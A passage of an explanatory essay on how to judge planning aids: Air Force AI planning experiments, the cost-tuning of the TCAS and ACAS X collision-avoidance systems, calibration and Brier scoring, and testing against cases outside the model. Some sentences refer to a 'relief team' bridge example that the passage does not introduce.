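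The 97% in September doesn't show that developers had fixed this fault, because the published scores don't separate out the plans that had to account for weather. The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so the organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the commander of the host squadron called weather a key focus of the round and something for the crew to work through.

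The 2026 rounds have so far added little about quality. In May the Air Force linked tools for identifying things to act on, matching forces to them and generating courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported faster decisions but gave no figure for viability, and the analysis was still under way. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the tool. But the team had also had a week's practice, so the comparison doesn't separate the tool's effect from what the people learned.

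Henley's article for Air Combat Command, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), dates the next round of experiments to July. Crews worked with and without the companies' tools, and software immediately showed them measurements of each run. Henley gives no scores for the plans. Ohlund says in the article that the experiments are moving towards problems with "no perfect answer". For those problems, the share of viable plans will be an even less useful measure of plan quality, because officers will mainly be choosing between plans that all work.

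### Costs for a collision and an alert

Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems can define failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, whose advice comes from a Markov decision process.

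*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how such a system chooses its advisories. There may be 10 million states, each describing the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories. A computer works backwards from the moment of a potential collision and fills a table with the lowest-penalty action for each state, which takes about ten minutes. In flight, the system assigns probabilities to the possible states once a second and uses the table to choose an advisory.

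A near collision has a large cost and an alert a small one. Reversing an earlier advisory or demanding a steeper climb costs extra, and there is a small reward for ending an alert. If $p_0$ is the chance of a near collision without an alert and $p_1$ the chance with one, then, ignoring later changes of advice, the system should alert when

$$C_{\text{collision}}\,(p_0-p_1)>C_{\text{alert}}$$

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. The system then alerts whenever its advice would cut the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. Increasing the alert penalty to 5 raises the threshold to 1 in 2,000, so pilots get fewer alerts and face slightly more risk.

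Safety alone is not an adequate measure of plan quality. An engineer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation points out that a perfectly safe system could be one that kept alerting pilots. In practice, they would stop listening. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that TCAS alerts so often near closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its advisories during the approach.

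### The pilot in the model

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on aircraft, only gives advice, so its value depends on what pilots do with it. It calculates that advice as if a pilot starts to respond after five seconds and then accelerates at a fixed rate. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, it advised one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and the aircraft collided. TCAS did not detect that the first crew was acting against its advice, so it never advised the other crew to climb.

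ACAS X treats the pilot's response as uncertain. In an invented example, a pilot who hasn't yet reacted has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second. The average delay is close to the one TCAS assumes, but about one pilot in six has still done nothing after ten seconds. A planner with this model can account for late responses when it chooses its first advisory, and can change the advisory if the aircraft doesn't move as expected. In a simplified example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the best action with less than five seconds left is not to alert, presumably because the pilot could no longer respond in time.

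### Nine optimal systems

The designers set the costs by trial and error rather than by asking how many alerts a collision is worth. They chose some costs, computed the table, looked at how the system behaved and changed the costs. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of this over fifteen months.

To measure safety, Holland and colleagues simulated millions of encounters. In the method described by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), a program generates flight paths from a statistical model, applies models of the sensors and the avoidance system, and tracks the outcome. To measure nuisance alerts, Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded in normal traffic around busy airports. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft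 pass each other with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet.

The first three versions of ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but gave more orders to climb or descend, the alerts that disrupt traffic most. The designers raised the penalty for all alerts and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of those orders with advice to level off or to limit a climb or descent. The designers also checked how often the system told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude, because pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when that is the safest course.

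For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without a collision avoidance system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with the ninth version of ACAS X. These totals include near collisions that the system's own advice causes, 16 with TCAS and 8 with ACAS X. ACAS X also gave 28% fewer orders to climb or descend. Holland and colleagues report that it reduced all alerts by 59% in their abstract, but by 50% in their results.

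Each of the nine versions was optimal for its own cost function, so the designers could not use optimality to choose among them. Instead, they used a standard from outside the model, requiring ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. The bridge beat the split load by the same test when the relief team counted both patients and vehicles. More than one version may pass this test.

Holland and colleagues ran both systems through identical encounters, which makes a comparison more precise. Suppose the relief team simulates floods to estimate the difference between the bridge plan and the split-load plan. If it tests each plan in separate floods, it needs more than six times as many floods for the same precision as if it tests both plans in the same floods, where much of the luck cancels out.

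The replayed encounters, however, come from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they may include few cases in which ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not, which would make ACAS X look better than it is. The designers' separate simulations of particular flight procedures reduce this risk somewhat.

### Checking the probabilities

If the simulation gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being sound when the real chance is 0.6, the team can't discover the error by simulating floods. It has to compare the planner's stated probabilities with what happens to real bridges. If the planner rated 20 bridges 90% likely to be sound and only 15 held, the team should be suspicious, because with a calibrated planner, 15 or fewer would hold only about 4% of the time.

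Calibration alone is a low standard. If nine bridges in ten are sound, a planner that reports 90% for every bridge is perfectly calibrated and can't tell a weak one from a sound one. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling them apart:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The planner that always reports 90% scores 0.09. The fallible dispatcher's answers would allow a planner to correctly rate seven bridges in eight at 98% and the rest at 36%, which scores about 0.05. The DASH operators' briefing included each weapon's probability of defeating a given target, so a future round could require a chance of success with every plan and score it this way.

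### Each member alone

Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on DASH, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". In pooled laboratory studies, such teams often did worse than their better member working alone, so the claim needs a test. The July 2025 round compared crews with and without tools, and the September figures compare machine plans with human ones. Neither published comparison covers people alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same kind of problem. A test should include all three and vary the order of the trials, so that practice doesn't favour the tool.

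A single team in each condition isn't enough either. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* describes

A paper, in a version dated 2016, describes an experiment at Fort Leavenworth in which eight army officers planned by hand and eight others used a set of aids that included CADET. The experimenters saw no sign that the software made planning more formulaic. Each side had only one team, so any difference between them could have come from the officers rather than the software.

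### Cases outside the model

An average over simulated cases covers only the cases somebody thought to simulate. To test the relief team's planner, an examiner could leave a washed-out culvert on the detour out of its data, give it readings from the wrong river gauge, or have the driver turn back halfway. Nobody knows how often such things happen, so the examiner should report these results separately from the average. The useful measurements are how many patients go untreated and whether anyone notices the problem while the team can still change the plan.

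Past accidents are an obvious source of such cases, but engineers can easily patch a system for them one at a time. After Überlingen, engineers modified TCAS to handle that situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that making it robust to other surprises required a new design. Replaying Überlingen alone would not distinguish a patched system from a robust one, so examiners also need simulated pilots who respond late, climb too steeply or do the opposite of what the system advises, in encounters that no radar has recorded.
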